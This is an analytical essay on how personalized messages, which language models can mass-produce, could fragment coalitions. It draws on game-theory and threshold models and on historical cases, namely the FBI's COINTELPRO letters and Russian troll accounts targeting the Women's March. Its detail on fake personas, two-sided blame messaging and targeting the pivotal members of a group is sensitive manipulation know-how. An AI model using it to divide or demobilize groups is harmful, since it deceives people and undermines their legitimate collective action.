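# Personalized Messaging and the Fragmentation of Collective Action

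## How tailored messages could divide a group

Collective action is effort by many people towards a shared goal that none of them can reach alone. Examples include strikes, protests and elections, where a single ballot almost never decides the result. Participants often belong to a coalition, which is a set of groups with different identities or priorities that act together for a shared aim. For example, dockworkers who fear for their jobs and fishing families who fear for their catch might form a coalition to oppose a harbour scheme.

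Opponents of coalitions have long been advised to divide them, and this has become much easier. Unlike a pamphlet or broadcast, which gives everyone the same words, a tailored message has content chosen to suit what the sender knows about the person or group receiving it. A language model can write a different one for every member of a union in an afternoon. Political campaigns have long practised a coarser version called microtargeting, which means sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on data about them. Most of this is harmless. The worrying uses are divisive messages, which are meant to make coalition members distrust, blame or leave one another, and demobilization, which means getting people to stay out of an action without changing which side they favour.

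Fragmentation is a coalition's loss of joint action. An observer can look for it in turnout, trust between partners and formal splits. Turnout is easy to count, but bad weather, fatigue and early success also lower it. Measuring trust requires surveys, ideally of the same members before and after the messages, with questions about the partner group as well as the cause. Failing that, researchers can look for indirect signs, such as an end to joint statements. Formal splits leave a record of names and dates, but they come late, and some organizations part amicably and continue to march together. A demobilizing message might also reduce turnout without weakening trust between the partners. A change in any of these measures does not identify its cause. Attributing it to the messages requires some idea of what would have happened without them, which is hard to establish in nearly every historical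 case.

### Why joint effort is fragile to begin with

People who share an interest may not work together for it, even when nobody is trying to stop them. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose 1,000 tenants would each gain 100 from a rent cut, and campaigning for it would take time and worry that each of them values at 5. If they all campaigned and won, they would gain 100,000 in total for effort worth 5,000. But if one tenant's effort raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, that tenant can expect to gain just 0.1 from effort worth 5. Tenants who stay at home also get the cut if the campaign wins, which is why this is called the free-rider problem. Olson concluded that large groups usually need something extra to hold them together, such as compulsion or a benefit reserved for members.

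Olson's tenant stays at home whatever the others do, but many people would gladly march with ten thousand others and dread being one of six. In *Divide and Conquer*, the legal scholars Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) use two games that capture this difference to classify ways of preventing cooperation. In a Stag Hunt, hunting together gives everyone the best result, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a hare alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, and only the prospect of many more rounds with the same partner makes cooperation worthwhile. An outsider who would lose from the players' cooperation can sabotage their communication, pay bribes or impose penalties. A message that raises doubt may be enough to stop stag hunters from cooperating. Free riders already have a reason to stay out, so a message would mainly have to weaken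 the rewards, habits and loyalties that had kept them in.

Tailored messages could plausibly fragment collective action in four ways. They can make a person less confident that others will act. They can blame a partner. They can carry private promises to different groups that the sender cannot all keep. Or they can hide from people that they share a grievance, so that no coalition forms.

### Expecting the others to stay at home

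The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled each person as having a participation threshold, the number of others who must take part before that person will join. The threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks, so it depends on circumstances as well as conviction. A teacher without tenure has more to lose from a failed strike than a tenured colleague, and will want more people to join first.

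Granovetter's example has 100 people standing in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the person at 0 still breaks the window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. This change raises the crowd's average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51.

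In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and joining stops when F(r) = r.

The effect depends on whose threshold changes. If the threshold of the person at 60 rises by one and all others stay the same, turnout drops from 100 to 60. If the person at 99 changes instead, turnout drops only to 99. The same small increase can therefore reduce turnout by 99 people, 40, or one, and a sender who somehow knew every threshold would need to message only one person to cause the largest drop.

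In other crowds, even a large change in people's willingness to join may have little effect on turnout. Suppose 30 people will come regardless and the remaining 70 each want to see 10 others first. A campaign that raises those 70 thresholds from 10 to 25 increases the group's average threshold from 7 to 17.5 but doesn't change turnout, because 30 people are already there. If the campaign raises them to 31, all 70 stay away. Researchers therefore can't estimate a message's effect on a movement by multiplying its average effect on individuals, which persuasion experiments mostly find to be small, by the movement's size.

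Granovetter also modeled a more realistic crowd of 100, with thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that value, nearly all of them do, even though the average threshold is unchanged. A divisive message that made some members more willing to protest and frightened others could therefore, in some crowds, raise the number of protesters from six to nearly 100 by widening the spread of thresholds.

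In the famous example, one person can bring down the whole chain, but that chain is fragile against almost any disturbance. When Granovetter and co-workers simulated crowds in which people give extra weight to what their friends do, the outcome of 100 rioters collapsed under nearly any pattern of friendship, most often to a single rioter. Chance has a similar effect. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city with one per cent of its people at each threshold from 0 to 99, about 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 per cent will have exactly one starter and nobody at threshold 1. Over half will therefore stop at one rioter or none, even without an opponent interfering. A movement that has lasted for years is presumably less fragile, and a protest that fails after a hostile message may well have been about to fail anyway.

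Granovetter made up the thresholds in these examples rather than measuring them in a real crowd. The people in the square can also watch one another, whereas a voter or a striker often has to decide beforehand, based on a guess about how many others will join. Convincing the person at threshold 1 that nobody else is coming demobilizes them just as raising their threshold to 2 would, without changing their opinion of the cause.

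### Blame, promises and separate deals

Blame can reduce the value of a partnership between groups. One message might tell fishing families that the dockworkers' leaders have already traded away the fishing grounds, while another tells the dockworkers that the families want the port closed. Neither message mentions turnout, but in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each side cooperates because it believes the other will keep cooperating, so a credible report of betrayal gives it a reason to betray first. The report can even become true, since a group whose partner treats it as a traitor has little reason to stay loyal.

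Private promises draw people away from a group by offering them something they want. A developer might tell dockworkers that the quay will double in size and tell families that it will stay as it is. The contradiction would be obvious in a single speech, but when the promises are private, the two groups will discover it only if they compare what they heard.

Tailored messages can divide a group even when they are true. Suppose a company wants to build a plant that would cost each of two residents' associations 10, and it needs the consent of only one of them. It offers the first association 11 and the second nothing. If the first association consents, it gains 1 overall, while the second loses 10.

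| | The second refuses | The second consents |
|---|---|---|
| The first accepts the 11 | 1 | 1 |
| The first refuses | 0 | −10 |

Accepting is the better choice in both columns, so the first association accepts. The company has imposed harm of 20 for a payment of 11. If the plant is worth 15 to the company, the company goes ahead and makes a profit of 4, but the three parties together are 5 worse off. This can happen without any deception, even if the offer is public.

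*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyzes the general problem of one party making offers to many others when each deal affects people who did not sign it. The party making the offers seeks the largest total gain minus what the others could get by refusing, so it profits from making refusal worse. When each deal harms those who stay out, the parties tend to make too many deals. Segal's examples include voters who sell their votes to the backer of a bad policy and workers who sign "yellow dog" contracts, promising an employer not to join a union.

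The two associations have a defence. The second stands to lose 10, so it could pay the first 2 to refuse, and both would come out ahead. For this to work, they must know about the offer, talk to each other, and trust each other to keep refusing even if the company offers 11 to the second association instead. Sabotaging communication, which Posner and colleagues group with bribery, undermines this defence, so a divisive message would make a separate offer more likely to succeed.

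Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees them, but not when offers are private and recipients hold "passive" beliefs, meaning that a surprising offer does not change a recipient's guess about what the others received. Private offers can still leave the two associations worse off. Under Segal's condition for private offers, if each association believes that the other has consented, it expects the plant to go ahead even if it refuses, so it will sign for a token sum. The company then no longer needs the lopsided offer of 11. It gets both signatures for almost nothing, and each association is right about what the other did.

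The size of a group and the order in which its members receive offers can leave them worse off. Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, studied a defendant who makes separate take-it-or-leave-it offers to several plaintiffs. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and they do worse as their number grows. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, derived the best order of approach for a large class of such problems. The first agent gets terms worth accepting whatever the others do, the second gets terms worth accepting once the first has accepted, and so on. This resembles the chain of joiners in the square, except that the order is chosen to benefit the party making the offers.

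In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) examined two remedies, a ban on making different contracts available to different agents and a ban on steering agents towards the outcome that the offering party prefers. Both typically reduced the waste. Requiring equal terms for everyone is about as close as a contract can come to a public speech. However, all of this work concerns offers with money attached, made to rational people who understand them, whereas a message with no incentive attached can change only what its readers believe.

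### Grievances that people cannot compare

In *Coalitions of the Scammed*, the law professor Andrew Miller describes a case in which the coalition never forms. His subject is personalized pricing, where a seller uses data about each customer to set that customer's price. Such a price fits the definition of a tailored message, though the seller wants a better margin and may not have thought about solidarity at all. One investigation found that the delivery company Instacart charged individual prices to shoppers at several grocery chains, with differences that could add up to about $1,200 a year for a family of four.

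Miller argues that to act together against a practice, people have to know that it harmed them, know why, and find others in the same position. Hidden pricing makes each of these harder. A shopper who pays more because software has classed them as distracted or recently bereaved sees only a price. They have no reason to look for the other distracted or bereaved shoppers, who make up what Miller calls a latent coalition.

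The argument is sound but limited, and the evidence for it is thin. Miller admits that these tools are hard to study in detail because they are invisible. Nobody has shown that overcharged shoppers would organize if they knew. Olson would have doubted it, because people tend to free ride when small losses are spread over millions of strangers. One of Miller's proposed remedies, the class action, also addresses that objection. It covers many people with the same small claim in one lawsuit, which exposes the pattern and spares each of them most of the cost of fighting it. A disclosure law, such as New York's recent statute on individualized prices, addresses only shoppers' ignorance.

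### Who gains when people are divided

None of this explains when disunity prevents a movement from reaching its goal, or who would pay to cause it. Two recent models address these questions.

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) consider artists who have already lost income to AI and workers in other threatened trades who have not yet lost any and prefer to wait. They model the conflict as a series of battles between a movement divided into m parts and an opponent s times as strong, divided into n parts. The loser of each battle gives up one part, until one side has none left. In the simplest version, with x = sm/n, the movement's chance of winning overall is (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), provided x is not 1. Against an undivided opponent of twice its strength, a united movement wins one time in three. If the movement splits in two, it wins 24 per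 cent of the time, and if it splits in three, 17 per cent.

Unity is not always best, even by this formula. Against an equally strong opponent divided into ten parts, a united movement wins 90 per cent of the time, while one divided into four parts wins 97 per cent, because the divided movement can lose more battles before it is defeated. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent, and they assume such an opponent from that point on.

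Their members then decide whether to unite. Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member now and benefits them later if the movement wins. A member agrees when the value of victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of victory, exceeds the sacrifice. In the example above, going from two parts to one adds 9.5 percentage points, so victory must be worth at least 10.5 times the sacrifice. A member who thinks the opponent is twenty times as strong expects a gain of only 2.3 points and will refuse unless victory is worth 44 times the sacrifice. Park and Tegmark call this defeatism. They derive four more weaknesses in the same way: caring little about the future, underestimating the harm, expecting to profit from the opponent's victory, and complacency. Defeatism and complacency are opposite mistakes, but both lead members to refuse to unite. Tailoring would have an advantage over a broadcast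 here, since a sender could tell the anxious members that the fight is lost and the confident ones that it is won.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that any single member can veto unity, so one discouraged person is enough to keep the whole movement divided. Most real coalitions go ahead with whoever turns up. The model also measures disunity by the number of parts and holds the movement's total strength fixed, so it cannot represent two organizations that separate, stay on good terms and divide the work.

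Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence preliminary. One of their cases is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organization that the packaging industry and its associates set up. Its advertisements held litterers responsible for waste, and Park and Tegmark say this divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up at once from those who wanted less packaging. The industry's role in founding the group is some evidence of its motive, but they offer no measurement of the division among environmentalists. They also collect remarks by leaders of AI companies that could encourage each of the five weaknesses in anyone who took them at face value, but concede that the remarks do not prove an intent to divide.

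*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support and cannot be sure which of two policies it will want next year. Reversing the present policy means moving opinion by 30 points if 80 per cent of the public backs it, but only 5 points if 55 per cent does. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the distance, as in Kunievsky's numerical runs, the longer move is 36 times as expensive. The elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, which makes a later reversal cheaper. It moves opinion faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

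If two opposed elites alternate in power, however, a public split close to 50–50 is also easy for the next government to win back. The elite in office may then prefer a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. In Kunievsky's simulations, such cohesive publics often stay as they are when persuasion is expensive. Once persuasion is cheap enough, no majority is large enough to deter the rival, and opinion drifts back towards an even split.

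Kunievsky's theory is about the elite's motive for persuasion, and it assumes, without examining the question, that persuasion works at a known cost. No message in the model is tailored to anybody; AI lowers the cost of persuasion and improves forecasts of which policy the elite will want next. Voters face just two options, and only the elite in office can sway them. The biggest gap for the present subject is that "polarization" here means an evenly split public, which is different from fragmentation. A country divided 50–50 may contain two solid coalitions with excellent turnout, and a coalition can fall apart while every member's view of the policy stays the same. Solid blocs would presumably also be harder to sway, yet in the model the cost depends only on how far opinion has to shift.

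### Manipulation, honest disagreement and open argument

Coalitions can also divide over ordinary disagreements, so a definition of manipulation based only on effects would include legitimate politics. Members who complain that their leaders ignore them may lower trust, reduce turnout at the next march and eventually found a rival group. They are entitled to do so. They speak as themselves and mean what they say, and the leaders can respond. An opponent who argues in public that dockworkers and fishing families want incompatible things is also practicing ordinary politics.

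Divisive manipulation depends on something its audience does not know, such as that the claim is false, that the sender told a partner group the opposite, or that the speaker never belonged to the movement. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Many such operations use fake personas, invented or stolen identities that make a message seem to come from someone else. One rough check for manipulation is to imagine that every recipient could read every version of a message and knew who had sent it. This would expose a developer who had made different groups incompatible promises about a quay, but it would not harm a union organizer who talks about night pay to the night shift and pensions to older workers.

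The check can pass harmful messages and fail useful ones. The open offer of 11 passes, yet it leaves the two associations a combined 9 worse off. A true report of a partner's secret deal would fail if it came from a hostile source under a false name, though members would still want to know about the deal. Some coalitions also deserve to be broken up. Posner and colleagues include antitrust law among their applications and discuss conditions under which dividing people makes society better off. Competition authorities deliberately divide price-fixing cartels by promising leniency to the first member who confesses.

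A reader cannot always tell from the wording whether a message comes from a real member or an opponent. "The leadership has never listened to people like us" might be a member's honest complaint or a line that an opponent wrote for a fake persona.

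## The FBI's letters to American protest groups, 1956–1971

From 1956 to 1971, agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wrote to American political activists under the names of invented fellow activists, hoping to turn the readers against one another. The letters were part of COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a set of five secret programmes against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black nationalist organizations, and the student and antiwar left. The main public account comes from a Senate inquiry under Frank Church, whose staff studied more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents and questioned both agents and targets. According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), headquarters approved 2,370 actions, about three a week over fifteen years. About 28 per cent aimed to set members of a group, or groups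 that might have been allies, against each other.

### From informer to letterbox

The FBI usually based a divisive letter on a quarrel it already knew about. The local office learned who distrusted whom from informers inside a group and sometimes from taps on the group's telephones. An agent drafted a message to exploit the distrust and sent it to Washington with a statement of its purpose. The office could not act until an official at the rank of assistant director or higher, often the director, J. Edgar Hoover, approved the plan. The office then reported any results, usually every ninety days.

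Agents had to write anonymous letters on shop-bought stationery, and they matched the style to the supposed author. They copied the handwriting and spelling of "the average Black Liberator member" for a letter meant to make the wife of a Black Liberators leader distrust him. Headquarters worried mainly about embarrassment to the Bureau. In 1970 it rejected a letter in which a supposed hired killer warned a Black Panther official to stay clear while the killer murdered the party's leader, Huey Newton. It objected that the threat might count as extortion, which the Bureau itself might have to investigate.

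Some of the material was genuine. The Bureau sent Jewish members of the Communist Party clippings about the Soviet Union's mistreatment of Jews, and Jewish supporters of the Panthers antisemitic statements from the Panthers' newspaper. The recipients might well have wanted to know these things, but the Bureau deceived them about who had chosen the material and why.

Other operations kept people away from a protest without dividing them. Before the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, antiwar organizers gave residents forms for offering housing to visiting demonstrators. The FBI's Chicago office filled in 217 of them with made-up names and addresses. Demonstrators made "long and useless journeys" looking for the houses, and the organizers then threw away every form they had received, presumably including genuine offers. The effect is unusually easy to trace because the forgeries did not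 need to change anyone's opinion of a partner or the cause.

### Preventing a coalition

The FBI (1967) opened its programme against Black organizations with a memo that named nonviolent groups as threats, including Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference. In March 1968 Hoover extended the programme from 23 field offices to 41 and set five long-range goals. The first was to prevent a coalition of militant Black nationalist groups. "In unity there is strength," he wrote, adding that an effective coalition might be the start of "a true black revolution". The other goals were to prevent the rise of a "messiah", prevent violence, discredit the groups and stop them from recruiting young people. Hoover wanted different methods for different audiences. He warned that publicity about violence would improve a group's reputation among Black radicals, so agents would have to discredit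 the group with them another way.

The Black Panther Party, based in Oakland, California, became the programme's main target, with 233 actions against it, nearly four-fifths of the total. One aim was to separate it from Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a mostly white left-wing student organization. Agents wrote to the Panthers' newspaper as "Soul Brother Jake", a Black radical who complained that SDS was using Black people and opposed community control of the police. They also posed as an SDS member and sent a Panther leader in New Jersey racist insults and taunts about Panthers whom a rival group had killed. This is the same two-sided blame as in the case of the dockworkers and fishing families, with a fake persona on each side. The Church Committee did not report a result for either letter.

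*The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, a companion report by the Church Committee's staff, examines the violence between the Panthers and other groups. In Chicago, the Panthers were trying to win over the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang led by Jeff Fort. By mid-December 1968 the FBI had learned that Fort was resisting. It also knew that he had heard about insulting remarks about his commitment to Black people and had promised to "take care of" those responsible, although he did not know who they were. The Chicago office proposed an anonymous letter blaming two Panther leaders for the remarks.

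Within days, a Ranger reportedly shot a Panther, and police arrested twelve Panthers and five Rangers. That evening about thirty Panthers went to the Rangers' headquarters, where Fort had about 100 of his men display their guns. He then met two Panther leaders, Fred Hampton and Bobby Rush, to discuss joining forces. Fort wanted the Panthers to join the Rangers, and Hampton wanted the reverse. A second meeting, on 26 December, ended in an argument. The next day Fort telephoned Hampton and gave the Panthers until the 28th to join him. Hampton gave him the same deadline to join the Panthers.

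On 13 January 1969 the Chicago office proposed a more dangerous letter, signed "A black brother you don't know". Its author would tell Fort that the Panthers blamed him for obstructing them and that "there's supposed to be a hit out for you". The office hoped he would retaliate against the Panthers' leaders. The office also considered sending the Panthers a similar warning about the Rangers, but thought it would achieve little because the Panthers were less prone to violence. Hoover approved the letter to Fort on 30 January.

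By then the talks had been over for a month, and Hampton had said in public that Fort had threatened to blow his head off. The letter therefore cannot explain why the two groups failed to unite. It could have made a reconciliation less likely, or led to violence, but the Church Committee's staff found no evidence connecting it to later clashes. Rush told the staff that William O'Neal, an FBI informer among the Panthers, had helped start one of these clashes in April by telling armed Panthers that Rangers had shot one of their members and insisting that they retaliate. The staff had no confirmation of this. If it is true, the Panthers were acting on the word of a man they knew, whereas the letter was anonymous.

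### Cartoons and a broken truce

In southern California the Panthers' rival was the US Organization, a Black nationalist group led by Ron Karenga. The two groups were already close to war in November 1968, when Hoover ordered field offices to propose "imaginative and hard-hitting" ways to exploit their differences. On 17 January 1969, US members killed two Panthers, John Huggins and Alprentice "Bunchy" Carter, at the University of California, Los Angeles.

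The FBI's San Diego office responded with cartoons in which US appeared to mock the Panthers as corrupt and ineffective. In the first week of March it mailed one of them to five Panthers and two underground newspapers. The Panthers believed US had sent it. But on 21 March members of the two groups met, and the Panthers' San Diego leader said his members would hold no grudge over the killings. The office learned of this on 27 March and asked headquarters the same day for permission to send three more cartoons. On 2 April the groups held another friendly meeting, with no weapons on show. The office mailed the cartoons soon afterwards.

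On 4 April, Panthers chased US members out of a San Diego park, and US members broke into a Panther class and roughed up a woman. The head of the San Diego office credited the cartoons, which he said had convinced the Panthers that US was about to attack. He cited an informer who had said several times that the cartoons were "really shaking up the BPP". His explanation is plausible because a truce between armed groups depends on each expecting the other to keep it. But the office had mailed the new cartoons only about a day before the clash, so many Panthers may not have seen them. The informer may have been describing the effect of the earlier mailing.

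US members killed two more Panthers that year, John Savage in May and Sylvester Bell in August. Two of the four Panthers they killed in the feud had died before the FBI's San Diego office mailed its first cartoon. The office proudly reported "shootings, beatings, and a high degree of unrest" to Washington, but admitted that it could not credit any specific action with contributing to the situation. The Church Committee was certain that senior officials wanted violence, but it could not directly link any of their efforts to a particular attack. By May 1970 the Los Angeles office was complaining that local Panthers were too frightened of US to fight, and it planned to tell US where and when to find them.

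### Newton and Cleaver

The best evidence that a letter changed someone's behaviour comes from a quarrel inside the Panther party. In March 1970, while Newton was in a California prison and another leader, Eldridge Cleaver, was living in Algeria, the FBI sent Cleaver an anonymous letter claiming that party leaders in California were trying to weaken his influence. According to the Bureau's later information, Cleaver assumed that the writer was Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, and he expelled three international representatives because of the letter.

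Headquarters then prepared a letter from "Matthews" to the party's chief of staff, David Hilliard, suggesting that Cleaver had lost his judgement. It told its representative in Paris to post the letter when the real Matthews was passing through the city. In May, a Panther official took a copy to Algiers, where party members compared it with the earlier letter and realised that something was wrong. Some leaders suspected the FBI or the CIA, while others blamed Panthers in Paris. Suspicion eventually settled on the party's own members in Europe.

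After Newton left prison in August, the FBI increased its efforts. The Los Angeles office wrote that "distance and lack of personal contact" between him and Cleaver offered an opportunity. After a disappointing Panther convention in Washington, agents around the country sent complaints about it to the two men and to party headquarters. They posed as white revolutionaries, a Black student at Columbia University and the Young Lords, a Puerto Rican group allied with the Panthers. In February 1971 FBI headquarters gave 29 field offices eight days to propose further ways of dividing the party.

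Later that month Cleaver criticized the party's recent expulsions on television and suggested removing Hilliard. Newton then expelled Cleaver. In March the FBI declared the differences between Newton and Cleaver apparently irreconcilable and chose new targets.

Kathleen Cleaver, a Panther and Eldridge Cleaver's wife, told the Church Committee that the letters had caused disruption and confusion. "We did not know who to believe about what," she said. Unlike the agents, she could not earn a commendation by saying the letters had worked, though as a party member she might have preferred to blame outsiders for the split. She also attributed the uncertainty to the whole situation, not just the letters. The party was short of money, its leaders lived on different continents, and Newton was disciplining senior members. The FBI took partial credit for his behaviour, but could not know how he would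 have acted without its letters.

### What the claims of success are worth

Field offices had good reasons to report that their letters worked. Headquarters told them to credit the FBI's action whenever the cause of a result was in doubt, and often rewarded good results with a commendation or bonus. Even so, they reported results for only 527 actions, or 22 per cent. Some effects may have gone unnoticed, since a person can lose trust in a colleague without telling an informer. But given the instruction to claim doubtful cases, the low figure suggests that the programme did not regularly break up its targets.

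Senior officials were not sure either. George Moore, who oversaw the programmes against the Klan and Black nationalists, thought the Klan programme had worked much better because the Bureau had more informers in the Klan. He told the Church Committee, speaking of Black groups' failure to unite, "Maybe we just gave it a nudge." No Bureau witness considered the programme against the student and antiwar left effective overall.

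The timing of the letters makes their effect still harder to judge. Agents looked for existing quarrels and wrote more when the quarrels grew worse. Groups that received many letters would therefore have split more often than other groups even if every letter had gone unread. A fair test would compare them with groups that had similar quarrels but received no letters, but agents told to exploit every opening would have left few such groups alone.

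The FBI used many other methods against the same people. It passed information to police that led to raids and arrests, persuaded landlords to evict Panthers, tried to get activists fired and spread false rumours that members were informers. The Los Angeles office claimed that harassing interviews and similar tactics had halved US's membership. The Church Committee thought that an open visit could be more disruptive than an anonymous letter, because people can dismiss a letter as the work of a crank.

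Pressure from headquarters probably led agents to write some of the letters whether or not they worked. In *There's Something Happening Here* (2004), a study of COINTELPRO's actions against the Klan and the New Left, the sociologist David Cunningham emphasizes how the FBI's own organization shaped what its agents did. For example, the November 1968 order against the Panthers required field offices to submit proposals every two weeks. An office could comply by proposing another letter, even if the last one had achieved nothing.

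### When a split is fatal

Even a letter that split a group would not necessarily have harmed its cause. The classic reason to think it would comes from the sociologist William Gamson's 1975 study of 53 American protest groups. According to Ghaziani and Kretschmer's *Infighting and Insurrection* (2019), Gamson considered internal disputes almost universal but found that formal splits were associated with failure. He blamed poor methods of resolving conflict. However, he measured conflict only by formal splits, so his study provides little evidence about groups that argued but stayed together.

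Failure can also cause splits, or a third factor can cause both. Kretschmer notes in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that after a movement wins a major demand, some members may leave and the rest may argue about what to do next. Splits are also common when a movement is growing, because there are enough members and money to support two organizations. These splits attract less attention because the original group survives. The National Organization for Women, for instance, lost some members over abortion and others over the Equal Rights Amendment in its early years. It continued, and some who had left over abortion founded their own group.

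Gamson also found that centralized groups were better at avoiding splits. The Panthers complicate this finding, since Newton had enough authority to expel the party's whole Algerian section. A strong hierarchy may keep ordinary members together while making a group more vulnerable to a quarrel between its leaders, which an outsider can worsen with letters to just two people.

In *How Social Movements Die*, the political scientist Davenport examines outside pressure and internal division together in the case of the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organization that wanted a separate state. He argues that governments try to stop a movement from recruiting, motivating, calming and preparing its members, while its organizers plan for what they expect the government to do. The result depends on how each side responds to the other, so the same pressure could ruin one group and leave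 a better-prepared one intact.

Davenport says in the closing chapter of *How Social Movements Die* that to measure the damage, researchers need to know what a group was like before, during and after the pressure. The Republic of New Africa, for example, struggled to attract members and money in its early days, according to the book. Someone who studied the group only after the government acted might blame repression for weaknesses it already had. In another chapter, *Killing Social Movements from the Outside or the Inside*, Davenport's signs of a movement's decline include the departure of core members, a sharp fall in activity and a fundamental change in aims. A single angry resignation after a forged letter would be weak evidence of decline by that standard.

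Pressure can also strengthen a movement. *The States Must Be Crazy* (Davenport and Loyle, 2012) summarizes forty years of research as showing that dissent consistently brings more repression, but that the effects of repression on dissent vary. A common enemy gives rival groups a reason to cooperate. In December 1968, Hampton told Fort that they could not let "the man" keep their groups apart. Their alliance still failed, because they disagreed over which group would join the other.

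Preparing for infiltration can also harm a group, because a group that expects informers may start to suspect loyal members. In San Diego, agents telephoned Panther leaders anonymously and named other members as police agents, while real informers spread the same rumours. A group of Panthers then accused three members of working for the police, and the field office boasted that one of them had fled the city. In February 1971 Newton's brother received an anonymous warning that Cleaver's followers planned to kill him. It was so specific that he thought someone inside the party must have written it, and Newton became convinced that one of the party's leaders was an informer. The FBI had got the details by tapping the party's telephones.

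## Russian accounts and the Women's March, 2017–2018

The agents who ran COINTELPRO needed informers and wiretaps to learn which activists distrusted one another. By 2017, activists were having many of their quarrels on social media, where a stranger could read them and join in under a false name. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organization in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, paid employees to do this, and the Women's March was one of their targets.

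The Women's March started with a Facebook event that Teresa Shook, a retired lawyer in Hawaii, created after Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election. Experts estimate that more than four million people marched across the United States on 21 January 2017, the day after Trump's inauguration. Some came to support abortion rights, immigrants or changes to criminal justice, and many simply wanted to object to the new president. By January 2019 the coalition had split, and organizers were preparing two rival women's marches in New York.

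### Finding a line that worked

Ellen Barry's *How Russian Trolls Helped Keep the Women's March Out of Lock Step* (New York Times, September 2022) reconstructed the Russian campaign. According to Jezebel's summary, *Russia Reportedly Used Social Media Bots to Derail Women’s March*, teams of copywriters began each shift by searching far-left and far-right news outlets for extreme material, then criticized the march in the voices of invented Americans. Some posed as Black women who resented white feminists, others as conservative women who disagreed with the march's beliefs or men who thought the marchers were "hairy-legged whiners". Other personas were transgender, poor or anti-abortion. The operators tailored their messages to factions rather than individuals, and anyone on Twitter could read them all.

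Attacks on Linda Sarsour, a Palestinian American activist and one of the march's four co-chairs, drew more response than any of these. Over the next 18 months, the IRA and Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, spread hostile stories about her. The research group Advance Democracy counted 152 Russian accounts that posted about her. The JNS opinion column *Left-wing anti-Semitism broke up the Women's March, not Russia* puts their output at 2,642 tweets, which is about 17 per account, or five a day if they all fell within the 18 months. Jezebel reports that 1,157 right-wing accounts used the same language. Sarsour received hate mail, and a protest led her brother to leave his job and later New York.

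In *The Gender Dimensions of Foreign Influence Operations*, Bradshaw and Henle (2021) examined 7,506 English-language tweets about feminism and women's rights from accounts that Twitter had attributed to Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The Russian accounts often repeated feminists' own criticisms that their movement was too white for Black women, too liberal for conservative women and too wealthy for poor women. Bradshaw and Henle argue that the accounts did this to stop women from seeing themselves as one group. Bradshaw later pointed out, in American University's *Disinformation, Part 2*, that fact-checking is little use against messages that draw on real inequality and mistrust.

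Only a small part of the Russian output was of this kind. The IRA posted 150 such tweets, about 6 per cent of its tweets in the sample, and the GRU posted 46. Far more of the IRA's tweets were general abuse of feminism, which seems more likely to have entertained antifeminists than to have divided feminists. The sample may understate how common divisive messages were, because it includes only tweets with certain hashtags, such as #feminism and #WomensMarch, and would miss a fake persona's complaint about white feminists if it had no hashtag.

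The GRU accounts suggested that Sarsour wanted to impose sharia law or was secretly a jihadi terrorist. They and the other state accounts rarely tagged the women they attacked, so the women would not usually have received a notification. Bradshaw and Henle could not measure the effect on real people because Twitter did not disclose how many followed the accounts, and its retweet figures did not separate real users from other state-run accounts.

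### The members' own quarrel

The members who broke with the march cited antisemitism and the leaders' ties to Louis Farrakhan, reasons that had little to do with sharia. Farrakhan heads the Nation of Islam, a Black religious movement, and is known for antisemitic remarks.

The trouble may have begun at the organizers' first meeting, in November 2016, less than a week after the idea for the march arose. Several sources for Tablet's *Is the Women's March Melting Down* alleged that two future co-chairs, Tamika Mallory and Carmen Perez, said there that Jews bore a special collective responsibility as exploiters. *The NYT finally writes about anti-Semitism in the Women's March* (2018), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reproduces part of the two women's response to the New York Times. They condemned antisemitism and denied asking another organizer, Vanessa Wruble, to leave because she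 was Jewish, but acknowledged that the group had discussed the role of Jewish women at that meeting.

In February 2018 Mallory attended the Nation of Islam's annual gathering in Chicago. She had said the group was important to her as a young single mother after her son's father was murdered. In a speech at one event, Farrakhan greeted her and claimed that Jews control the FBI, according to The Forward's *Support For Women’s March Softens Among Jews Amid Perceived Anti-Semitism*. When critics objected, Mallory denounced antisemitism on Twitter without mentioning her connection to Farrakhan, according to WNYC's *Women's March Organizers Face Backlash for Links to Farrakhan*. Sarsour and Perez defended her, angering more people. The Women's March then said that Farrakhan's statements did not fit its principles, but it did not apologize. Its Rhode Island chapter broke away that year.

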